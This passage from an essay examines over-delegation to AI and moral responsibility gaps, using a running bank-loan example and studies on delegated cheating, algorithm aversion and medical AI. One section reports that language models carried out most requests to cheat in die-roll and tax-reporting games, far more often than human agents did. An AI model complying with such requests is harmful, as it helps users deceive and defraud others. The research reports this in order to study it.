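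Wiles's explanation in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* is that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve did. She interpreted the requests for further review in the same way, as managers passing on a job they no longer regarded as theirs. The paper's figures also allow a kinder reading. Under the ALEX-3 label, managers in the subgroup were about 17 points more likely to match their requests to their performance, asking for help when they had caught few errors and not asking when they had caught most. Many of them had reviewed badly and were right to want someone else to look. The organisation still needs a second reviewer, who might have been unnecessary if the first had read more carefully.

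The drop seems to depend on an AI system holding a role that the managers' own organisation treats as real. For managers elsewhere, ALEX-3 may have been just an odd name for software. The word "employee" alone does not explain the drop, because managers in the subgroup did no worse when they believed a human employee had written the drafts.

Perhaps the most worrying result for a bank is that managers missed most of the planted errors, whatever label the drafts carried. They caught only about 41% when they believed that a tool had written the drafts, and about the same share in the other groups. If the bank's reviewers caught the scoring system's errors at that rate, the reviewed machine would cost £246 per application, against £250 for the officer. A bank that had assumed its reviewers would catch nine errors in ten would have expected £50. The rate may be different for loan files than for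 budget documents, but the loan officer works under time pressure, as the managers did.

### Asking for cheating without spelling it out

People may also hand over a task because they would be ashamed to do it themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how delegation affects cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and reported them, earning one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

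In the first study, 597 people either reported their own die rolls or instructed a machine to report for them. The researchers assigned those using the machine one of three ways to instruct it. Some had to write a rule for each number, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to tell it, for instance, to report a two as a six. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

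| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same percentages among those who did. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish to think of themselves as honest, which is hard for someone who has just written a rule to report twos as sixes. Someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine and can claim not to have asked for any lie. The drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, which the researchers had not anticipated, is harder to explain this way.

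The experiments are stronger evidence about what people ask of a machine once they have delegated than about whether moral distance makes them delegate. The researchers predicted that more people would hand over their reports when they could give vague instructions, but about half did so whichever method was available. In later studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

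Delegating to a machine can also remove a person who might refuse. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not clearly differ between the two kinds of agent. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, and the researchers paid them to follow their instructions. Most still did not comply with requests to cheat as much as possible, while the models nearly always did.

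In another study, participants earned money and reported their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across both games, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 95% in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced compliance with cheating requests more than any general reminder about honesty did.

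A die game played for a few cents is very different from lending, but something similar could happen at the bank. A manager who wanted to stop lending to small bakeries might once have had to tell his officers, and one of them could have objected. With a scoring system, he can ask the software firm to minimise losses without mentioning bakeries. If the system then refuses most bakeries, he can say with some justification that he never asked for that.

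### Who pays for the errors

An institution can delegate too much simply because others bear most of the harm, even if no one is inattentive or squeamish. In the earlier loan example, the bank bears only a tenth of the £10,000 cost of an error, so it saves £30 per application by replacing the officer with the machine. But the average loss to applicants rises by £180, so the total cost per application rises from £250 to £400.

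On these numbers, the bank would keep the officer only if it bore more than a quarter of the loss. It might still pay for human review, but not enough for good review. Replacing a reviewer who catches 30% of the machine's errors with one who catches 90% reduces the total cost by £240 per application, but the bank's share of that saving is only £24. If giving reviewers enough time to read the files cost £50, the bank would not pay for it.

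A more accurate machine can further weaken the bank's motive to review decisions. If a new version got only 0.4% of applications wrong, a £10 review that caught nine in ten of its errors would still be worth doing, because it would prevent £36 of losses. But the bank would bear only £3.60 of those losses, so it would stop reviewing. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on a related difficulty with the reviewers. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study how firms run their operations, argue that as AI systems become more reliable, it may become harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them.

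The same conflict can arise between a bank and its own staff. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses a worker who decides whether to do a task herself or delegate it to AI without checking. The organisation wants her to delegate only if it does not lose by it on average, counting errors. She will delegate even at a loss to the organisation, as long as the average loss is smaller than the value she places on the effort saved, because she gets the whole benefit of that saving. If delegating a file loses the bank £20 on average but spares her work that she would pay £30 to avoid, she will delegate it.

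The model also predicts more over-delegation when a system is "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than at others. A jagged system can be less reliable in use than its average test score suggests. The bank's scoring system is jagged because it did far worse with businesses that had closed for part of the year.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* presents another model, in which rational workers who differ only slightly in how well they can check an output may behave very differently. Suppose a bank officer loses £300 of her bonus for each error she lets through, and values the effort of checking a file at £10. The machine gets 4% of files wrong, so catching every error would save her an average of £12 per file. Checking is worthwhile for her only if she catches more than about 83% of the errors. An officer who would catch 85% checks every file and lets through errors on 0.6% of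 them, while a colleague who would catch 80% checks none and lets through errors on 4%. If the bank saw only those results, it might conclude that the second officer was careless or naive, when she had responded sensibly to her bonus scheme.

Both models are theoretical and do not measure how often workers behave this way. Some workplace evidence suggests that people save themselves effort by leaving more work to their colleagues. In a survey for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to the people who received its output. When senders had not reviewed the output, recipients had to verify its claims, cut it down or redo it. One complained of polished drafts whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Since these complaints come from recipients, they may exaggerate the problem. Unlike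 the baker, who does not see his score, recipients at least have a chance to notice bad work and send it back.

### When people trust machines too little

People trust machines too much, but they also reject machines that would do better than they do, so making them more suspicious is not a sufficient remedy. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this rejection algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The model's mistakes put them off, and they forgave a person more readily for the same mistake.

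In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that lay people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

In a well-known medical study, doctors gained little from a capable model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

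Some of the physicians may have ignored good advice, while others may have asked the model poor questions or used it only to look things up. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work suggesting that physicians benefit more when they also have training in AI. That would be consistent with either a lack of skill in using the model or a lack of trust in it.

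Physicians in ordinary practice may also copy a model less than laboratory studies suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers took this as evidence against direct copying. But the comparison looked for a general change in the notes, so it could easily miss a few errors that physicians accepted from the chatbot.

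These results can be partly reconciled. People tend to trust a machine too little when they have seen it fail or are confident in their own expertise, and too much when they are busy, inexperienced or unable to check the answer, or when its early outputs have been right. The same person can do both. A doctor might ignore a model on a familiar disease and follow it on a rare one, which could be sensible, but only if the model is good at rare diseases.

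Too little trust can also persist. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* points out that workers who use a system only where they already trust it may never discover that it has improved elsewhere. The loan officer, by contrast, may trust the system too much. She would probably become more sceptical if she saw it make mistakes, but the only mistakes she sees are loans that go bad, never wrongful refusals. She could end up distrusting its recommendations to lend while still trusting its recommendations to refuse, which would not help the baker.

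## How a harm can end with nobody responsible for it

Somebody is at fault in most cases of over-delegation, but a harm can also be nobody's responsibility. This can happen when a machine does something no one could predict or control, or when so many people shape a decision that none of them did enough to be responsible for the result.

### Nobody in control

People already have a way of assigning responsibility for machines, and Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, began with it. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows roughly what a burning candle does, and this shared knowledge serves as its manual. Matthias, writing in 2004 at the University of Kassel, argued that the arrangement breaks down for machines that learn. His argument runs as follows:

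1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. A manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for the machine while it behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers for it when it does not.
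3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so its behaviour departs from any specification the manufacturer could have written.
4. The operator therefore cannot predict the machine from its manual, and the manufacturer cannot predict it after delivery.
5. So neither has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is the software that controls the elevators in a tall office building. It learns by trial and error where people are waiting. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it might learn to keep idle elevators there, and afterwards it has to unlearn this. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because the system learns by making them. Matthias imagines that such a system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the software has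 adjusted itself to the building since delivery. The manufacturer may even be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but that proof does not rule out a long wait on a particular morning. The building's manager, who only switched the system on, knows even less about how it will behave.

Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies, for use in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms. A false alarm may cause a healthy patient serious distress and financial harm. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, who favored the less dangerous kind of error and made the limitations known. There is also no expert on site to blame, since the clinic uses the machine because it has no expert.

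The cancer example does not really fit the argument. The false alarms do not depend on anything the machine learned after delivery, and the designers chose to accept them. The designers could predict that there would be false alarms but not who would get one. Matthias considers this kind of knowledge too weak to make someone responsible. He argues that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, that does not rule out a particular error. But people are often responsible for harms they could predict only in this way. Nobody would excuse a factory owner who knows that his unguarded saws injure about one worker a year just because he cannot say which worker will be next.

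Matthias accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault. A technician on Earth might steer a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He feared that learning machines would make such cases common in ordinary life, where people expect someone to answer for a harm. He thought giving up the machines was unrealistic because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

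Many of the systems that institutions buy today do not learn in use and change only when the developer releases a new version. This weakens the third premise, because a bank can test a version in March and expect the results to hold in April. But the bank still lacks the manual because, as Matthias also pointed out, nobody can look inside a neural network and read off what it has learned or failed to learn. People have to infer this from tests, and a bank that tested its system in a region without floods would have learned nothing about how it handles floods. The argument therefore still holds, but only for situations that the tests did not cover.

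Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asked who should be charged when a machine does it.

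The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they told the armed forces that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who sent it into battle anyway took on that risk. Sparrow excuses the programmers mainly because an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

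The commanding officer seems a better candidate to hold responsible, because he knew the weapon might go wrong. Armies hold an officer who orders an artillery barrage responsible for the people killed by shells that miss, because he accepted that some would. Sparrow agrees that this is fair for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does but don't determine it.

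The machine is the last candidate for responsibility, but Sparrow argues that nobody can be morally responsible unless it makes sense to punish them, and that punishment requires suffering. People could imprison or destroy a robot, but this would count as punishment only if its suffering moved them as a human being's does, and if they would feel they had wronged it should it turn out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person's life at risk.

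Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes enough of his own decisions that his commander does not fully control him, but he understands too little to be responsible for them. Sparrow expects the same to be true of intelligent weapons for the foreseeable future. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. One could still hold the commander responsible, but then he might be punished for something he could not control.

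The argument depends heavily on the difference between a machine that is unpredictable and one that really chooses, a difference Sparrow admits is "somewhat mysterious". Nothing about the bank's scoring system suggests that it has aims of its own, so by Sparrow's reasoning the bank is in the same position as the artillery officer and remains responsible. Sparrow also sees a version of the problem when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have to rely on a computer that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the computer marks an aircraft wrongly and the pilot shoots it down, it is not obvious that the pilot is responsible. The loan officer relies on the system's score in much the same way when the letter about the flood is not in the file.

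### What counts as a gap

Neither argument includes an exact definition of a gap, and later definitions differ on some of the cases that matter most here. In 2019, Johannes Himmelreich proposed three conditions for a gap, as Da Silva reports. The first is that a minimal agent, one that acts towards goals but cannot be morally responsible, did the harmful thing. The second is that nobody is responsible for it, and the third is that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The first condition rules out floods and landslides, because they do not act.

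Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that seems fitting and the responsibility that anyone can bear. This definition goes back to a 2018 account by Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, in which there may be no candidate for responsibility, or the candidates' individual accountability may fall short.

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the baker. If the officer deserves even a little blame, somebody is responsible for the refusal, so Himmelreich's second condition fails and there is no gap under that definition. There may still be one under the mismatch account. The accounts can also differ in which machines they cover. A formula in a spreadsheet hardly acts towards goals, so Himmelreich's definition would not cover it, however much harm it caused, whereas the mismatch account does not require an agent.

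The mismatch account fits ordinary complaints better, because people who have lost a great deal are rarely satisfied to learn that someone was slightly careless. But it needs a standard for how much responsibility there should be, and a large loss can distort people's sense of that. The baker lost his lease partly because the refusal came in a bad month. His anger may be in proportion to the loss of the lease rather than to the wrong done to him, which was a careless reading of one file. Da Silva therefore requires the intuition behind a gap to be robust and, plausibly, justified.

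### What the delegator knew

Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments are harder to apply to a machine that is bad at its job. The elevator and the weapon in their examples are sophisticated and mostly work, whereas an incapable machine makes many mistakes, which are evidence that it is unfit for the job. Both philosophers also allow for ordinary fault. Sparrow holds negligent programmers responsible, and Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings. So it makes sense to ask what the delegator (here the bank) knew about the machine before declaring a responsibility gap.

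It may have known that the machine was not good enough. The branch manager with his spreadsheet knew this, and some of the officials behind Robodebt had good reason to. The manager could not predict which applicants the spreadsheet would get wrong, but he could have prevented all of its errors by not using it, so he had all the control that responsibility requires. There is no gap here under Himmelreich's definition, and hardly any room for one under the other.

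A bank that did not know may still have been able to find out. The philosopher Holly Smith examined this kind of fault in her 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*. In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know the treatment is dangerous, but he would have known if he had kept up with his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to keep up a "benighting act", because it leaves him unaware of the danger when he later treats the baby. A bank commits a benighting act if it buys a scoring system without a trial, or leaves complaints from flooded shopkeepers unread.

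Philosophers disagree about what such a person is to blame for. Some hold that the doctor is to blame for the baby's injury. Others hold that he is to blame only for not reading the journal, and that the injury was bad luck, since other doctors neglect their journals without hurting anyone. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have defended an even more lenient view, on which ignorance excuses a person unless it can be traced to something they did while knowing it was wrong. On this view, a bank whose managers sincerely believed a trial was unnecessary might be innocent.

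The lenient view would make gaps very common, with or without machines, because it also excuses careless surgeons and drivers. Negligence law is stricter and holds people to what a reasonable person in their position would have known. If that is the right standard for blame, a bank that should have known about its machine is at fault, and its fault is much too close to the harm for an obvious gap under the mismatch account.

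The most disputed case is a bank that knows it is unsure of the machine's error rate. Suppose it thinks the machine is equally likely to get 1% or 4% of applications wrong. If each error costs £10,000, using the machine alone would cost either £100 or £400 per application. The average is £250, the same as the cost of the officer. If the bank decides to use the machine alone and the rate turns out to be 4%, it has knowingly taken a risk, although it never knew that the machine was inadequate.

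In this example the bank has a poor excuse, because it could have run a trial. If a trial revealed the true rate, the bank could use the machine when the rate was 1% and keep the officer when it was 4%, at an average cost of £175 per application. Over 10,000 applications the information would be worth £750,000. A bank that skipped a £50,000 trial took a risk without good reason, and criminal law uses the term recklessness for consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk.

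Culpability is harder to assign when the risk was reasonable. If an operation kills one patient in fifty but is the best option, a surgeon who performs it well is not usually to blame when a patient dies. Yet Sparrow would say that an artillery officer is responsible for every shell that lands in the wrong place, even if the barrage was justified. This disagreement is partly verbal, since the officer is answerable for the deaths but need not be culpable. It is also partly real, because some people think that anyone who chooses to gamble with other people's interests takes on the losses as well as the gains.

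That thought applies more strongly to the bank than to the surgeon. The surgeon's patient agreed to the operation and stood to benefit from it. The baker did not agree to have the bank test its machine on him, and most of the savings went to the bank. Matthias answered, in the case of the cancer program, that society as a whole decides to accept a risky technology because its benefits outweigh its risks. This is plausible for a public health service that has debated the matter, but a private lender cannot so easily claim that society made the decision.

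Finally, the bank may have had no way of knowing about the flaw. Suppose it ran a careful trial and read every complaint, and the developer warned it of every known weakness. The system still treats a flooded bakery as a failing one, because its data included no floods. If the officer had no letter to read, each person has met any reasonable standard of care, and the baker has still lost his shop to a mistake that a human lender would have had to answer for. Of the four possibilities, this is the only clear candidate for a responsibility gap.

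A bank that uses an incapable machine will find it hard to stay innocent in this way. A system that gets 4% of applications wrong makes 400 errors in 10,000 applications, and a bank that looks for errors will find some of them. To find wrongful refusals, it could lend to a small random sample of the people the machine would have refused and see how many repay. After that, it can no longer say that it had no way of knowing, so somebody is almost certainly to blame by the time the machine fails a fiftieth flooded baker, even if nobody may have been to blame for the first.

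The argument from control applies best to machines that are good enough to trust and then fail in a way nobody had seen. When a machine was never good enough, someone usually knew this or should have found out. The exceptions are early failures and reasonable gambles. In large organisations, it may also be hard to say who should have found out.

### Many hands

Organisations had trouble assigning responsibility long before they used learning machines. In 1980, Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of identifying who is morally responsible when many people contribute to an outcome. This description fits two situations. In the first, somebody is fully responsible but outsiders cannot tell who, as when a bank's records do not show which manager switched off a warning. Better records could solve that. There is a responsibility gap only in the second, where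 everyone's conduct may be known in detail but does not add up to enough responsibility for the harm.

The philosopher Philip Pettit devised an example in which complete records do not help. An employee-owned firm is considering cutting pay to buy new safety equipment. A committee of three votes separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the equipment would work, and whether the staff could bear the loss of pay. It will approve the pay cut only if a majority answers yes to each question.

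| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the equipment work? | Is the loss bearable? | Does the member favour the pay cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | The procedure approves it |

Every member thinks that one of the requirements is not met and so opposes the pay cut, yet the committee approves it. If an employee complains, any member can show from the minutes that she voted consistently and against a necessary step. Da Silva describes this as a case where there may be nobody the employees can fittingly blame.

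A bank could adopt its scoring system in the same way. Suppose three managers must decide whether the system can refuse loans without an officer, and they must find it accurate, lawful and easy to appeal against. Each manager doubts it on a different point and would have kept the officer, but each point still wins two of the three votes, so the system goes live. If the baker then loses his lease because the appeals desk takes four months to reply, the manager who doubted the appeals process has a good defence.

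The other two are harder to excuse, because they voted that appeals would work and they were wrong. If they had seen figures showing a four-month delay, they are culpable for that vote, whatever they thought of the system as a whole. A gap remains only if they too had good grounds for their votes. Responsibility may also lie with whoever chose to vote question by question. A single vote on the pay cut would have defeated it by three to nothing. But then the committee could not have given its reasons, because a majority would have accepted each argument for the pay cut while all three members rejected the conclusion. Institutions that have to justify their decisions to the public therefore have some reason to keep voting question by question, even though doing so creates the problem.

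### Procedures that always leave someone responsible

If some procedures produce gaps, an institution might try to choose one that does not. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, summarise a discouraging result that Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved in 2018 about decisions like the committee's. Any procedure that never leaves a gap or fragments responsibility must be a dictatorship, meaning that one person determines the outcome. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different aspects of a result, as the bank's managers would be if one answered for the appeals desk and another for the accuracy of the scores.

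The result applies to a particular kind of group decision and a particular idea of responsibility. Because a single committee vote rarely guarantees anything, Braham and van Hees ask whether a person failed to take the action most effective in preventing the outcome. Within those limits, an institution that wants shared decisions must accept either occasional gaps or divided responsibility. Divided responsibility seems much less bad, since the baker could at least find out who was responsible for the part that failed.

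Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov study decisions that people make in turn, each knowing the earlier choices. Under their stricter test, someone is responsible for a bad outcome only if she had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. If nobody had such an action, there is a responsibility gap. If several people had one, responsibility is diffused, and each can blame another.

Who is responsible, if anyone, can depend on the order of decisions. In one of their examples, a dance team has one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, and will be disqualified unless Ann and at least one of the men wear the same colour. They choose costumes without consulting one another, and all three colours differ. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If the colours still differ when Ann chooses first and the men can see her choice, both men are responsible,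 because either could have matched her. If the colours differ when she chooses last and can see the men's choices, she alone is responsible, because she could have matched one of them and neither man could have been sure of a match.

This suggests that the bank can make someone responsible by putting a person last and giving her the power to decide. A loan officer who can override the score would then be solely responsible for every wrongful refusal. But the test doesn't consider whether she had the baker's letter, or time to read it. Someone can be responsible by this test without being to blame. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a driver brakes for a yellow light and a lorry hits him from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so only the car's driver could have prevented the collision, by driving on. The test makes him responsible for it, although he was trying to obey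 the law. The formal results are better read as being about control, which is only one condition for culpability.

Having people decide one after another does not always remove a gap in this sense. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses and an innocent prisoner is executed. The board could not have saved him by itself, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not save him once the board had refused, so neither meets the test. A bank would create the same structure if every loan needed approval from an officer and then from a credit manager. Most people would say the board is obviously responsible, since its refusal was enough to ensure the execution. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that responsibility can be defined that way, and the gap then disappears.

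Jiang and Naumov also examine how hard it is to check a procedure for gaps. A procedure has none if, for every harmful combination of choices, somebody could have acted to prevent the harm whatever the later participants did. This is easy to check with three people, but forty yes-or-no steps, which is not many for a chain of software and staff, produce more than a trillion combinations. They prove that the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Checking for diffusion is somewhat easier in theory, and checking for both at once is no harder than checking for diffusion alone.

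A broader theorem deserves less weight. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims that once AI systems in a feedback loop with people are autonomous enough, no scheme can fully divide responsibility for the results. The proof assumes that nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome. Under that assumption, a bank that knowingly ran a 1% risk of ruining a customer could bear at most 1% of the responsibility for ruining him.

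*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a more useful way to think about the gaps that remain. Two factories stand on a river, and each has enough waste to kill all the fish. The first dumps its waste, then the second does. Neither is responsible for killing the fish, because the first could not have stopped the second from dumping, and by the time the second acted it was too late to save them. But if the first had held back, the second could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible for killing them if it dumped its waste. The first is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

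There can also be a gap at the second level, and someone may be responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if a fixed number of people each act once, in order, the gaps end after at most as many levels as there are people, so every bad outcome has someone responsible for it at some level. The theorem does not cover people who act repeatedly, for whom an earlier result allows many more levels, and it relies on the same narrow test of control.

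Their everyday example is a conference that receives a paper and never reviews it. If the organisers assigned a reviewer, she is responsible; otherwise, the chair is responsible for the lack of a reviewer to blame. A bank's directors would be in the chair's position if they let a scoring system refuse loans without deciding who would check it or hear complaints. They may have had no way of knowing that the baker's score was wrong, but they could have given somebody the job of finding out.

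## What is missing, and whether the gap is real

Assigning someone to check scores would help people like the baker only if the problem was a lack of checking. He might equally complain that he has nobody to blame, that nobody can tell him why the bank refused him, or that nobody who built the system ever thought about businesses like his. Philosophers have called each of these a responsibility gap. Some philosophers doubt that machines create such gaps, and others think the gaps exist but do little harm.

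### Blame, explanation and care

Matthias was concerned with culpability. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats the culpability gap as one of four. The others concern moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, and even machines that do not learn can contribute to them.

Their example of a culpability gap is a crash involving a partly automated car. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, a third builds the machine learning, and data from other drivers may keep changing how the car behaves. Government agencies set the standards and license the driver. The crash may have been avoidable, yet everyone may have a good excuse, because no one alone could have predicted or prevented it. The same gap exists at the bank if everyone took reasonable care and the system still wrongly judged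 a flooded bakery to be a failing business.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to have an excuse will take less care. They also fear that fewer victims will get compensation, and that people with no proper target for their anger will stop believing that anyone can put wrongs right. The point about compensation is the weakest, since people can be liable for compensation without being to blame.

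Moral accountability is their term for answerability in everyday life. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis, and the system's designers may not know either. The loan officer may likewise be unable to explain her decision to the baker. This gap may also change how the loan officer works. People come to understand their own conduct partly by explaining it, so if she never has to give reasons, she may stop looking for them.

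Public accountability is the duty of a public body to explain itself to a forum, such as a parliament, that can question and judge it. It applies more clearly to a government agency than to a private bank, so suppose an agency ran the loan scheme. Its officials once used discretion in each case. Automation moves much of that discretion to the programmers who turn the rules into software and the analysts who choose the data. Outsiders rarely see their work, and many of them are private contractors who do not answer to voters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of welfare systems in American states, where contractors could not or would not explain mistakes. When agencies also share data, a citizen may never learn which of them introduced an error.

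Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and to promote goals that society shares. Some people do not recognise this duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that she benefits the public by making life more convenient, and that her product's effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. Others recognise the duty but cannot fulfil it, like soldiers who know the laws of war but have too little training on a new weapon, or who give in to pressure from their superiors. The bank could have both problems, with a developer who thinks his only job is to make predictions accurate and an officer whose manager reprimands her for every override.

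A failure of active responsibility often means that someone is culpable. If the developer should have asked how his system treats businesses that close for a few months, he is at least partly to blame for the baker being refused. So a gap in active responsibility can exist without a culpability gap, and may even rule one out.

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a further gap, the retribution gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) summarises his argument, which draws on psychological evidence that people have an innate desire to see someone punished for a serious harm. If robots cause more of these harms and nobody deserves punishment for them, that desire will have no proper target. The gap can remain even if someone is responsible. The baker may learn that the officer deserves a mild reprimand for reading his file too quickly and still want the bank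 to dismiss her.

Steven Kraaijeveld replied that intuitions about retribution are a poor guide to who deserves blame. If he is right, the baker's unsatisfied anger is not evidence that anything is missing. But the anger could still do harm, because people who want a culprit may settle for a scapegoat, which is one of the dangers Danaher had in mind.

Da Silva objects to the fourfold scheme because it groups different problems that need different solutions. The loan example supports his objection. If the agency published its contracts, a parliament could question it more effectively, but the officer would have no more time to read files. Better training for developers might prevent another wrongful refusal, but it would do nothing about one that had already happened.

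Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that the four gaps are distinct but argue that they are connected, so closing one often requires attention to the others. They want institutions to design for all four together. That may be good advice for a bank setting up a lending system, but using a single name for four problems is risky when describing what has gone wrong. A bank could install software that explains its scores and announce that it had closed the responsibility gap. The dispute over whether gaps are real is mostly about culpability, although answerability also matters.

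### Whether someone is always responsible

Himmelreich defines a gap fairly strictly and doubts that autonomous weapons create one. A commander may not control which people such a weapon kills, but he controls the risk that it will kill the wrong ones, because he can decide not to use it. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control to make the commander responsible.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, supports a similar conclusion with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she knew she might have one and chose to drive anyway, so most people would hold her responsible. Someone who deploys an autonomous weapon or rides in a self-driving car also knows, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen, though not when or where. The chapter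 concludes that a lack of control over the machine does not by itself create a gap, but allows that there may be one if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

The example is persuasive largely because the driver seems reckless. Suppose instead that she has had no seizure for ten years, her doctor has cleared her to drive, and she is no more likely to cause an accident than anyone else. Many people would then feel sorry for her rather than blame her. Every driver knows she might injure a cyclist one day, and people do not usually blame careful drivers who do. Control over a risk makes someone culpable if the risk was unreasonable, so the argument supports blaming a bank that skipped its trial. It gives much less reason to blame a bank that took a reasonable risk, or that could not have known how its system would treat a flood.

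Daniel Tigard rejects gaps for a different reason, arguing in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, of which blaming is only one. Even if the baker cannot fairly blame anyone, he can demand an explanation and press the bank to change its ways. People have always adjusted these practices to whoever they are dealing with, responding differently to a child than to an adult, and Tigard expects them to do the same with machines.

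One can reply that if the baker lacked a culprit, an explanation doesn't supply one. Tigard could answer that responsibility was never a single thing that could go missing. Yet Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also start from the idea that responsibility takes several forms, and they conclude that the gap is real. If there are four kinds of responsibility, there are more ways to hold someone responsible, but any of the four can be missing, so the idea that responsibility has many forms does not show on its own that there is no gap.

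Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI does harm, too many people are responsible rather than too few. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's well-known case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver told the parents it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, even though he is not to blame. He should tell them what happened and how he tried to prevent it, and acknowledge his part in their child's death.

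Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, where "strict" means that it does not depend on fault. Someone has it for a harm if she meets two conditions:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

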